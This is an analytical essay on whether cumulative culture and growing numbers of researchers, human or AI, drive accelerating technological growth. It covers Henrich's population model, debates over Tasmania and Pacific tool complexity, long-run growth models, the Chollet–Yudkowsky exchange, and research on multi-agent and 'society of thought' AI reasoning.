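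More contact can slow innovation by reducing the differences between people's ideas. Derex and Mesoudi's *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures* describes an experiment in which closely connected groups converged on similar solutions and then innovated more slowly than loosely connected ones. In models that include recombination, culture accumulates fastest at intermediate levels of contact, because people lose skills when they have too little contact and run out of different ideas to combine when they have too much. The best level may depend on the skill, since occasional visitors may not stay long enough to give the repeated demonstrations that a difficult skill can require.

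### How a population loses a skill

Henrich's 2004 model shows how a ratchet can slip. Each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Copying is imperfect, so the typical learner falls short by an amount a. But luck, experiments and inferences make some learners better than others, and b measures how widely their results spread. If these results follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a long upper tail, average skill z changes in each generation by

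Δz = b(ln N + 0.577) − a

In Henrich's model, a large population is more likely to include someone who matches or surpasses the most skilled person of the previous generation, and the next generation can then copy that person. Skill grows if the population is above a threshold size and declines if it is below. The threshold is higher when a skill is harder to copy relative to how much learners' results vary.

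| Average loss a, as a multiple of the spread b | Smallest population that keeps the skill |
|---|---|
| 4 | 31 |
| 5 | 84 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | about 1,700 |

When a = 5b, a community of 200 gets better at the skill from one generation to the next. If rising water cut off 50 of them, those 50 would slowly lose the skill, even though each person is as clever as before.

Because of the logarithm, each doubling of N adds about 0.69b to the change in skill. In the same example, growing from 100 people to 200 makes progress nearly five times as fast, but growing from 100,000 to 200,000 makes it only about 10 percent faster. Returns to population are much weaker here than in the idea-production equation, where doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2^λ regardless of how many there already are. A distributed account in which large populations keep gaining from further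 growth therefore needs to include recombination, specialisation or something else that Henrich's model leaves out.

### Tasmania and the Pacific islands

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and archaeologists had argued that the Tasmanians' technology became simpler afterwards. Henrich built the model to explain this change. He proposed that isolation left learners with fewer people to learn from, and that the remaining population was too small to sustain the more difficult skills.

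The Tasmanian case is weaker than its fame suggests. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, note that bone points are the only type of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. They made these by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. They stopped probably around 4,000 years ago, but continued to make woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which seem harder to learn. If their population had been too small to maintain difficult skills, they should have lost these harder ones before they lost bone points.

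Henrich and colleagues leave Tasmania to a separate paper, adding that little in the theory depends on one example. They say, though, that critics should consider the whole set of skills that bone tools belonged to. A simple needle, for example, might matter only to people who also know how to make fitted clothing. This argument could support the explanation, but it would need evidence that the Tasmanians lost such a set of skills. Derex and Mesoudi list warm clothing among the losses, but a review cited in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* counts clothes among the more complex things that Tasmanians went on making.

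The Pacific islands provide a better test, because the sea limits contact and makes populations easier to count. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island groups around the time of early European contact. They counted the tools and the working parts in each. As the science writer Matt Ridley explains, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counted as 16. Hawaii had the largest population, with 275,000 people. The island groups with larger populations had more varied and more complex tools.

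Ten cases is a small sample, and large islands may differ from small ones in more than population. But the result has support from *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), which found that population size predicted both the number and the complexity of tools among 40 farming and herding groups. Mark Collard is also the second author of the 2016 critique, so the critics are unlikely to have overlooked this evidence.

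### Group size in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the problem of counting ancient populations. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes one that Maxime Derex and colleagues published in 2013. They divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and showed each student how to draw a virtual arrowhead or fishing net. The net was more complex and could bring a larger reward. Over 15 rounds, a computer scored each design by how much food it would catch, and players saw their teammates' designs and scores before trying again. Most players' first tools were worse than the demonstrated ones, but in groups of 8 and 16 the final tools were at least as good. These two sizes did about equally well, so the benefit of larger groups seemed to level off.

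Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had performed worse. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a group performing well. Andersson and Read argued that fewer large groups kept the net than the individual success rate in small groups would predict. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, objected that this calculation treats teammates as independent, and estimated that a single player had an 80 percent chance of drawing only the simple arrowhead by the last round. At that rate, the chance that at least one player still draws nets is 36 percent in a pair and 97 percent in a group of 16. A large group can therefore preserve a difficult skill without making any of its members better at it.

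Derex accepts this and considers it the main way group size helps. The data do not establish the stronger claim that individuals in larger groups also become better at the complex task. The trend is positive, but with a p-value of 0.11 it could easily be due to chance.

Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments from four research groups that support a positive effect of group size, using tasks such as knot-tying and image editing. In one of the exceptions, chains of participants folded and threw paper planes. Flight distance improved over the generations when participants learned from one predecessor, but not when they learned from two or four. Participants in the larger groups had access to better planes, but the experimenters suspect that seeing so many planes overloaded their working memory.

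Derex and Mesoudi reply that participants had to study each predecessor for 90 seconds in random order, while Henrich's model assumes that learners choose whom to copy. This is a fair objection to using the experiment against the model, but it also implies that more teachers help only if learners can tell which one to follow. Many of the supportive experiments also depart from the model by letting participants combine ideas from several people, so a positive result may show the benefits of recombination instead of protection against loss.

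### The case against population size

Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the model's assumption that everyone copies the best. In their simulations, population size made no difference when learners copied only their parents or the most common behaviour, and it mattered only within a certain range when they copied at random. They cite field studies in which people in small-scale societies learn mostly from their parents.

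Henrich and colleagues answer that the 2004 paper had already covered the mixed case. If a share p of learning is from the most skilled person and the rest is from parents, the change in skill is p times as large, and the threshold population stays the same. The effect vanishes only at p = 0. They also argue that people typically learn first from their parents and later from anyone noticeably better. For example, Aka foragers in central Africa report learning most skills from a parent, but boys learn to hunt from great elephant hunters. The Aka also could not have acquired the recently introduced crossbow through their parents alone. In another study in the Congo Basin, adults' food taboos did not match those of their parents, even though people tended to say they had learned them at home. The reply seems convincing on this point, since the model requires only a little learning from experts.

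The critics have a stronger case on the comparative evidence. They found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Only two, the Pacific study and one of 45 food-producing groups, supported an effect of population size. In four of the other six, complexity was related only to environmental risk. The proposed explanation is that people who face unreliable food supplies make more specialised tools. Neither of the two supporting studies had controlled for division of labour. Larger societies often have more specialists, such as blacksmiths, who have time to master difficult techniques, and this could produce the correlation without Henrich's mechanism. Later, *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) went further, arguing that all the data on hunter-gatherers' tools favour the risk explanation.

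Defenders reply that most of these studies counted the wrong population. They argue that the studies should have counted everyone who shares information, which may be far more people than the members of one band or language group. In two hunter-gatherer societies, people typically interact with more than 300 adults of their own sex over a lifetime, while a male chimpanzee interacts with about 20 other males.

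This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If unmeasured contact can explain every negative result, then positive results from farmers on the same continents should also count for less, because they lack good contact data too. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* adds that the number of people who effectively share a trait depends on how they transmit it. When many learners copy one person, that number can fall well below the census count. Future tests would have to measure contact and transmission instead of inferring them from the results.

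Genetic estimates of ancient populations have not settled the matter either. In 2009 Adam Powell and colleagues used a related model to argue that differences in population explain why complex tools and symbolic behaviour appeared at different times in different regions. Vaesen and colleagues cite newer estimates in which these behaviours appeared in Africa while populations were shrinking and in Europe when the population was at a historic low. Henrich and colleagues point out that in such estimates, a change in how much populations mix can look like a change in their size.

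Derex and Mesoudi suggest that the rival explanations answer different questions. Environmental risk creates a need for complex tools, and the number of connected learners limits people's ability to meet it. In Australia, for example, nobody invented the bow in some 50,000 years, though it is hard to believe that no one there would ever have found it useful. Prehistoric hunters in Texas, by contrast, got the bow from outside. If this is right, adding people does not guarantee more complex tools. Population size should then not predict complexity everywhere, which makes the many negative results less surprising.

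The evidence for cumulative culture is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any formula relating culture to population. The critics do not dispute that people inherit and improve techniques, but they question how strongly population size matters compared with need, specialisation and the ways people learn.

### Humans, chimpanzees and the "self-improving" civilisation

According to the popular argument from brain size, humans differ so much from chimpanzees because their individual brains are slightly better, which suggests that slightly better AI could bring a similarly large return. Another explanation is that most of the difference comes from social learning. Henrich also applies this explanation to Neanderthals, whose simpler tools some scientists had taken as a sign of lower intelligence. Yong (2013) reports in *United We Improve* that Henrich thinks "it's better to be social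 than smart" for producing complex tools, and that Neanderthals may just have lived in smaller, more scattered groups.

The two readings are difficult to separate because brains and culture probably evolved together. *Animal and human innovation* notes that bird and primate species with larger brains innovate more, which suggests that individual brains matter. But it also cites Muthukrishna and Henrich's argument that the human brain became so large partly because of feedback from social life and culture. A brain slightly better at copying could have made it possible for knowledge to accumulate. The growing stock of knowledge would then have favored still better copying and produced most of the later gains in ability. In that case, the gap would include the results of a very long period of accumulation, so its size would not measure what a small improvement in intelligence achieves by itself.

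In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued against an intelligence explosion on the grounds that human intelligence depends on culture. A human raised outside culture does not develop human intelligence, he wrote, and a brilliant person 10,000 years ago had little opportunity to use their ability. He held that most of our intelligence lies outside our brains, in books, tools, institutions and other people. He also argued that no single human has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own. He expected civilisation to do so eventually, but thought the resulting AI would be no more able than a single human to design its successor alone. Chollet concluded that civilisation is already a self-improving system, and that it has improved only at a roughly linear pace.

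Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He repeatedly asks why Chollet's arguments would not also show that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees, too, depend on their bodies and surroundings, and the smartest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket was not evidence about what humans could do. He adds that the range of human talent doesn't show how far intelligence can go, because all humans have nearly the same brain design.

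Chollet's side can answer the first part of this by saying that humans escaped the chimpanzees' limits by building a civilisation. But Yudkowsky's point about limits still holds, because even if every human achievement depended on culture, a very different mind might not need as much of it, or need it for as long. Chollet shows that some outside experience is necessary, but Yudkowsky is right that we can't infer from this whether acquiring enough of it takes three days or three decades.

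Yudkowsky cites Go as an example of how short that time can be. Human players built up their knowledge of the game over many generations, and no one could reinvent that knowledge alone and then beat a top professional. AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players after three days of playing against itself. This refutes any general rule that a single system cannot outdo accumulated human knowledge. It is weaker evidence about designing AI, where no rules immediately determine which design is better.

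He also cites a chess game that Garry Kasparov played against thousands of people, who coordinated through an online forum with the help of four chess masters. Kasparov won, and Yudkowsky infers that humans combine their brains very inefficiently, probably because speech is so slow. The inference is sound, and it implies a limit to what adding more people can achieve. But Kasparov, like his opponents, had learned from generations of earlier players, so the game doesn't measure what an individual could do without culture.

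Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether brains are currently the bottleneck. Chollet says that brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times as fast, with access to computers but no new physical experiments, and guesses that progress might be 50 times as fast. He offers the figure only as an illustration, but in choosing it he allows for a large loss to other bottlenecks and still gets an enormous acceleration. Yudkowsky also thinks that a graph of world economic output refutes the claim that progress is linear, though he broadly agrees that recent science has advanced at a steady pace, which he blames on human bureaucracies.

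Crivello objects in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* that Chollet undervalues exceptional individuals. Many physicists had better jobs and better-connected colleagues than Einstein did at the Swiss patent office, yet Einstein discovered special relativity. If one person can advance knowledge for everyone, then more and better minds should speed up progress, and AI can supply them by copying. The Einstein example shows that access to knowledge is not enough, but not that progress would have stopped without him. Crivello also credits Newton with calculus, but Leibniz worked it out independently at around the same time, as we would expect if both drew on the same existing ideas.

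Whichever history is correct, AI may not have to follow the human path. Humans need a ratchet largely because they forget, age and die, and because no brain can hold everything a society knows. Yudkowsky observes that each new human has to start from scratch, whereas software can be copied. A trained AI can pass on all it has learned without years of teaching. In Henrich's equation, that would reduce the copying loss, *a*, to nearly zero, so even one learner could keep a skill. But copying alone would not improve anything. The copies would still have to experiment, take in new information or find different ideas to combine.

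An AI could also start with the results of human culture by learning from what people have written. This gives it a large head start over a newborn human, but does not show how fast it could go beyond what it learned from people. Defenders of the classical account also cannot use the human example selectively. If AI is so different from humans that their dependence on culture is weak evidence about it, then the leap from chimpanzee to human is also weak evidence about what a slightly better AI could achieve.

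## When accumulated ideas produce exponential growth

A ratchet keeps a society from losing knowledge, but it does not determine how fast the society gains more. A common view is that knowledge grows exponentially. The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* argues that people should expect at least exponential growth, and its first example is Moore's Law. The purest version of the distributed account also needs knowledge to grow by a steady percentage every year, as many minds pool their ideas and each idea helps with the next. Pooling ideas produces that growth only if the supply of researchers also grows in a particular way.

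### A research staff that never grows

Imagine a society that forgets nothing, shares every result immediately and always has the same number of researchers. If ideas get harder to find, so that β is above 0, the idea-production equation has the solution

A = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

where technology starts at 1, g is its growth rate at the start and t is the time in years. Technology therefore grows only as a power of time. With β at 3, which is roughly what economists find for the US economy, it grows as the cube root. If g is 1.33 percent a year, the first doubling takes 175 years, the second takes 1,400 and the third takes 11,200. Nobody in this society has lost an idea or stopped working.

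Computer chips would have done much better, because their β is only about 0.2, so technology grows as the fifth power of time. If the semiconductor industry had kept its research staff at the 1971 level, the formula implies that chip density would have risen by a factor of about a thousand by 2014. On the Moore's Law trend, it rose by a factor of about three million.

A fixed staff can sustain exponential growth only if β is exactly 0. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* describes a similar "knife edge" in models where growth comes from accumulating capital. In practice β is above 0, so the staff has to keep growing, and sustaining exponential growth depends heavily on where the new researchers come from.

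### A million years of population growth

For most of history, better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) tested this loop against estimates of world population going back a million years.

| Date | World population | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% | 230,000 years |
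| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 15,000 years |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% | 1,200 years |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 120 years |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 38 years |

Between 10,000 BC and 1960, population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold. Across the whole series, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. Accumulation over this period therefore looked hyperbolic.

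Kremer also compared five regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the ice age. By 1500 the Old World, the largest, had the most advanced technology and 4.85 people per square kilometre. The Americas had 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. Tasmania came next in technology, and on tiny Flinders Island the last inhabitants had died out. If land area made no difference, the chance of the five regions ranking in order of size would be 1 in 120. That is suggestive, but the regions differed in more than size, and the Tasmanian evidence is disputed. When Kremer fitted the model to the Old World's density, it also predicted only about a sixth of the density estimated for the Americas.

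The loop broke in the second half of the twentieth century. In Kremer's fuller model, technology eventually improves faster than people can reproduce, so income per person rises, and richer people have fewer children. Ideas keep accumulating, but the number of people producing them no longer keeps pace. If population then grows at a constant rate and β is above 0, technology settles into exponential growth. The same process can therefore produce either curve, depending on how population responds to it.

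Even the older, hyperbolic part of the story depends on β. In Kremer's model, if land earns a third of output, the population growth rate is proportional to population raised to the power λ − β/3. If λ is 1 and β is 3, that power is zero and growth is exponential. Kremer also considers a land share of one tenth, which, for the same λ and β, makes the power 0.7 and growth hyperbolic again.

### Doubts about the early data

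In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel reviewed the sources and found very little support for a hyperbolic trend before the Industrial Revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a single jump would explain this acceleration at least as well as a long-standing trend.

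In the discussion that followed, Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were probably too noisy to use. But he thought discarding them removed only one data point in favour of continuous acceleration, along with one of the main points against it. The reliable data begin around 1500, and he thought a few separate exponentials were a poor fit for the acceleration in growth since then.

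Both can be partly right. Growth must have accelerated at some point, because errors in the data could not turn a doubling time of many thousands of years into one of a few decades. But the estimates are much too poor to show whether growth accelerated smoothly between the first farms and 1500.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, had already proposed the main alternative, in which growth is exponential most of the time and the economy very occasionally switches to a much faster mode. Hanson modelled total world output, using population to estimate it for early periods, and found three modes. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and the industrial mode would eventually double it every 6.3 years. The fit had an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which would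 have reached infinity in 2004.

A model with this many adjustable numbers ought to fit well, so its record since then is a better test. Hanson's preferred version implies that world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. A simpler version, in which the current mode has a 15-year doubling time, is a little closer, implying growth of about 2.4-fold. Neither error is large for a model that covers two million years, but the acceleration that Hanson's preferred version predicted has not appeared. Hanson has also acknowledged, in Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*, that data on the forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor".

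Each growth mode was over a hundred times faster than the one before, and if another followed the same pattern, output would double in about two weeks. (The abstract of Hanson's later version gives a doubling time of days.) This is barely a forecast, because it generalises from only two transitions. But the pattern does show that growth can be exponential within each period and still accelerate enormously between periods.

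David Roodman, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, instead fitted a smooth curve that random shocks could push off course. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated from output since 10,000 BC that the growth rate rises with output raised to the power 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent. In the model's median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman reads this as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, not as a literal forecast.

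In a reply below *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate was proportional to output raised to a power of exactly 1, when any power above 0 leads to a singularity if the trend continues. He is right, so rejecting Kremer's particular curve does not reject hyperbolic growth in general. But Roodman also found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and conceded that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics might be no more insightful than a rough verbal argument.

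### Steady growth from ever more researchers

Roodman's most useful point is that steady exponential growth is what needs explaining. If every input to growth, including population, responds to output, steady growth almost never happens. Economists get it from their standard models by assuming that something outside the model grows steadily.

For Charles Jones, that something is the number of researchers. Many growth models of the early 1990s set β at 0, which implied that a larger research staff would make the economy grow faster. Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had risen roughly fivefold since 1950, but growth had not sped up.

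Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for the same pattern in particular industries, products and firms, and found it everywhere they looked. Across the US economy, research effort had risen more than 20-fold since the 1930s, or about 4 percent a year, while productivity growth had stayed level or fallen. If β had been 0 for computer chips, the 18-fold increase in research effort behind Moore's Law would have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks.

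In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) converts these findings into values of β, assuming that λ is 1. The last column of the table applies those values to a technology that is to improve by 2 percent every year.

| | β | Returns ratio r | Yearly growth in research effort needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 0.2 | 5 | 0.4% |
| Whole US economy | 3 | 1/3 | 6% |
| Corn and soybeans | 6 to 7 | about 0.15 | 12 to 14% |

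Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the rule and then describe ideas as "harder" to find whenever sustaining that growth takes more effort. Chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so doubling their density again meant a much larger absolute gain than earlier doublings had. The objection to the word "harder" is fair, but it supports the main finding, because steady percentage growth is a demanding standard and industries have met it by hiring more researchers.

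The supply of researchers can grow exponentially because people reproduce in proportion to their numbers. Jones argues that better education cannot replace this population growth. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, then giving everyone 20 years of schooling multiplies research productivity by a fixed factor. Productivity would keep growing at a steady percentage rate only if each generation studied longer than the last.

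US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, as Roodman notes. Income per person kept growing at much the same rate, which is awkward for this theory. Part of Jones's answer is that ideas cross borders, so a country's growth depends on research in the whole world. Jones also estimates that population contributed only about 20 percent of US growth since 1950. The rest came from more education, a better match between people and jobs, and a rising share of people in research. None of these can rise forever, so the steady 2 percent growth of the American economy may be partly a coincidence, the combined effect of several temporary improvements.

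Estimates of r also depend on whether one counts people or researchers. Kremer combined the ancient population record with modern growth rates of 2 percent for technology and 1 percent for population, which gave λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, and so r = 2. Bloom and colleagues' data give 1/3. Much of the gap arises because research effort grew about four times as fast as the population in Kremer's calculation. The count of researchers is more relevant to questions about AI, because AI would add researchers without adding people. Using that count may still understate r if the early figures missed many inventors who worked outside laboratories.

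### What coordination adds

The best reason to think that accumulated ideas could speed up the production of new ones is that they can be recombined. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman compared research to plant breeding, where breeders cross existing varieties to get better ones. He concluded that the capacity to turn promising combinations into something usable ultimately limits growth, because a society would have more than enough combinations to try.

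Suppose a society has 1,000 ideas, which form 499,500 pairs. It can test 1,000 pairs a year, and one in a hundred yields a new idea. In the first year it gains ten ideas, which create about 10,000 new pairs, ten times as many as it tested. It will never run out of pairs to try, but it still gains only ten ideas a year, so growth is linear. If its testing capacity grows by 4 percent a year, its stock of ideas will eventually grow by 4 percent a year too. Recombination can keep ideas from running out, but in this example the growth in testing capacity alone determines whether the stock of ideas grows linearly or exponentially.

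Larger groups might also be better at testing. Kremer cites the economist Simon Kuznets's argument that innovation concentrates in cities because a large population allows closer intellectual contact and more specialisation. A town with one doctor needs a generalist, while a large city can support someone who treats only diseases of the retina and notices things a generalist would miss.

In *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (2007), Luís Bettencourt and colleagues found that the number of new patents in American metropolitan areas rose with population to the power 1.27. A city twice as large produced about 2.4 times as many patents, or some 20 percent more per person. Some of this difference may arise because inventive people move to big cities. The study also compared cities at one time, so doubling the population of every city might not have the same effect.

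Even if the whole effect is real, it does not lead naturally to exponential growth. When Bettencourt and colleagues modeled a city's growth with faster-than-proportional returns, the city's size grew to infinity in finite time unless major innovations reset the process, and the resets had to come at ever shorter intervals.

Large groups also lose time to duplication and communication. Researchers who don't know about one another's work repeat it, and those who try to keep up spend their time talking. Ten researchers form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. If each of the hundred spent an hour a week with every colleague, they would each spend 99 hours a week talking before doing any research. Dividing into teams and reading summaries saves time but allows some duplication. The parameter λ reflects the net effect of the gains from contact and these losses, and it could be above or below 1.

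The estimate r = 1/3 compares how fast technology and research effort actually grew, so it already includes whatever cities, journals and the Internet contributed. Raising it because coordination is valuable would count those contributions twice. If λ was 1.27, the same history implies a β of 3.8 instead of 3, and r is still 1/3.

A single improvement in coordination, like a one-off increase in the number of researchers, would speed up growth only for a while. With β at 3, a better way of sharing results that doubled what every researcher achieves would eventually leave technology 26 percent more advanced than it would otherwise have been. With a fixed number of researchers, coordination could sustain exponential growth only if it kept improving by a steady percentage, and that continued improvement would itself need an explanation.

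### Tenfold more AI researchers every year

When r is 1/3, research effort that grows by 4 percent a year makes technology grow by about 1.3 percent a year. If AI systems take over the research and their number rises tenfold every year because companies keep buying hardware, then in the long run technology multiplies each year by the cube root of ten, or about 2.15. This growth occurs even though discoveries have no effect on the number of researchers.

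Reaching that pace takes a few years. The table starts with AI research effort equal to that of the whole human research community and with technology growing at 1.33 percent a year.

| After | Research effort | Technology | Growth in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 2 years | 100 | 1.40 | 33% |
| 3 years | 1,000 | 2.64 | 89% |
| 4 years | 10,000 | 5.59 | 112% |
| 5 years | 100,000 | 12.0 | 115% |

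An observer in the third year would see growth rates shooting upwards and might reasonably suspect a singularity. By the fifth year they have almost stopped rising, and growth is exponential again. A closed loop would do far worse at this value of r. If AI did all the research on fixed hardware, and its numbers rose only through its own discoveries, technology would grow as the square root of time. (Most estimates of r for AI software are well above 1/3, so this comparison applies to technology in general.)

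The tenfold figure has some support. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that computing power at the leading AI companies grows three to four times a year, and that the number of AI models a given number of chips can run more than triples. Together, these increases multiply the possible AI workforce by about ten each year. But only the hardware growth clearly comes from outside the feedback loop. The increase in models per chip comes from better AI software, so it belongs inside the loop in a model of AI progress. If hardware alone counted, technology would grow by 44 to 59 percent a year.

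The example also extrapolates r far beyond the observed data. Bloom and colleagues observed research effort growing by about 4 percent a year, and nobody knows how much duplication there would be in a workforce that grew tenfold. If duplication halved λ from its historical value, long-run growth would be 47 percent a year instead of 115 percent. Waiting for clinical trials or harvests would slow growth further.

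Growth this fast would also end soon after the supply of hardware stopped growing, because the number of AI researchers would stop growing too. If the workforce in the table stayed at its fifth-year size, 100,000 times what it was at the start, technology would grow by 49 percent in the first year after that, 19 percent in the second and 7 percent in the fifth.

How long the supply could keep growing depends partly on who pays for it. According to 80,000 Hours, the revenues of leading AI companies have been rising four- to fivefold a year. If those revenues buy the next year's chips, growth in hardware no longer depends on outside funding. Revenue from better technology would then fund more researchers, much as better farming once fed more people, and growth could become hyperbolic until chip factories or power stations failed to keep up.

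## Collectives of AI agents as a route to superintelligence

An AI workforce that grows tenfold every year adds little if its members keep repeating one another's work. Some versions of the distributed account expect the opposite, that many AI agents working together could become superintelligent even if no single one of them does. (An agent here is an AI system, usually a language model, that can plan, use tools and act over many steps.)

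### A society instead of a single mind

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas call the idea that one machine will bootstrap itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argue from history that each earlier leap in intelligence created a new social unit of thinking rather than upgrading individual brains. Primate intelligence rose with the size of social groups. Language then let knowledge accumulate (Tomasello's ratchet), and writing, law and bureaucracy let people coordinate over longer periods than any one of them took part in. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy, so in that sense the system was more intelligent than the scribe.

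On this view, language models continue the series because they learn from the accumulated record of people communicating. The next leap would come from a mixed society in which eight billion people work with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of agents. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results, and a copy that got stuck could do the same. Nobody can correct billions of agents one at a time, so Evans and colleagues propose institutions with fixed roles, like a courtroom, which works the same way whoever the judge is.

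The essay contains no equation or growth rate, and none follows from its precedents. It compares the coming society of agents to a growing city, but in the model by Bettencourt and colleagues, a city grows hyperbolically until a major innovation resets its growth. Hanson's series of ever faster growth modes would also fit a history of new social units. A society of agents could therefore take off very quickly. It could also have few owners, since one company could run most of the agents.

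The precedents show that a group can do things that none of its members can do or even understand, so superhuman AI does not require a superhuman model. But they are much weaker evidence that better individual minds will not matter. In the first precedent, larger groups and better brains developed together, according to the social brain hypothesis that the essay cites. The later precedents involve humans, who could not redesign or copy their brains, so social organisation was the main thing they could improve quickly. AI developers can improve both individual models and how they are organised, so "almost certainly" is too strong.

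### Dialogue inside one model

The essay also rests on an experiment that two of its three authors helped to run. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied two "reasoning models", DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to these models and to ordinary models of the same size from the same families. Another language model searched the written reasoning for four signs of conversation: questions followed by answers, shifts of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and reconciliation. After adjusting for the length of the text, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart to pose and answer questions, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were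 46 and 38 points.

Kim and colleagues call this pattern a "society of thought". To test whether it makes models more accurate, they searched the internal activity of a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 for features associated with conversation. One of the 32,768 features was active at expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". When they strengthened this feature while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent. Pushing it the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent. All four signs of conversation became more common as the feature got stronger. But most of the gain was specific to this feature, since strengthening a random conversational feature raised accuracy only about 4 points more than strengthening a random feature of another kind.

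In a second test, Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, by rewarding correct answers and a correct format. Its accuracy on the puzzles rose from near zero to about 58 percent. Questions, answers and conflicts of perspective became more common during training, although they were not rewarded. A version first trained on examples of dialogue learned faster, reaching 38 percent after 40 steps, compared with 28 percent for a version first trained on monologue solutions to the same problems. The model given no examples eventually caught up. With another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the gap was wider after 150 steps, when the dialogue version reached 40 percent and the monologue version about 18 percent.

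These results are good evidence that something in the conversational habits helps, but it may not be anything social. The judging model counted phrases like "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict between perspectives, though a person checking their own sums might write the same. Strengthening the surprise feature also made the model verify its results much more often. In the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted, verification and similar strategies did not explain most of the gain, but the analysis does not identify what did. They decline to say whether the text is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind imagining it. Evans and colleagues go further than the evidence when they write that conversational structure "causally accounts" for the reasoning models' advantage, since the causal tests used much smaller models and mainly one kind of puzzle.

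Even on the social reading, the experiment provides little evidence about separate agents. The voices in one chain of thought share the same memory, so they don't have to send messages, wait for replies or find out what the others know. If one model can hold a useful debate with itself, that may even be a reason to use fewer agents. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports that a single agent playing each of a team's roles in turn could match the team on tests of coding, mathematics, question answering and planning. It also cost less, because it did not have to reprocess the shared material for each role. The result applies to teams made up of copies of one model, and the main tests used a fairly weak one, GPT-4o-mini. Separate agents can still work at the same time, hold more material between them, make independent attempts, or combine the strengths of different models.

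### Services, patchworks and organisations of machines

The idea that a system with many parts could have general intelligence predates today's language models. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that studies of superintelligence usually imagined a single mind pursuing goals, like an idealised human decision maker. Drexler started instead from how people produce AI systems and what they use them for. Research and development produces AI systems, which provide services by performing tasks. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can gradually automate it. Technology then improves recursively, leading to "comprehensive AI services", which can include the development of any new service that people want.

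In the workshop slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) says that "comprehensive" takes the place of "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), because the services together provide the generality. Drexler's system includes the feedback loop Good described, in which AI improves AI, but it doesn't require Good's single self-improving machine because no service has to redesign itself. The language models that followed are far more general than most single services require, which weakens the case that generality has to come from the system as a whole.

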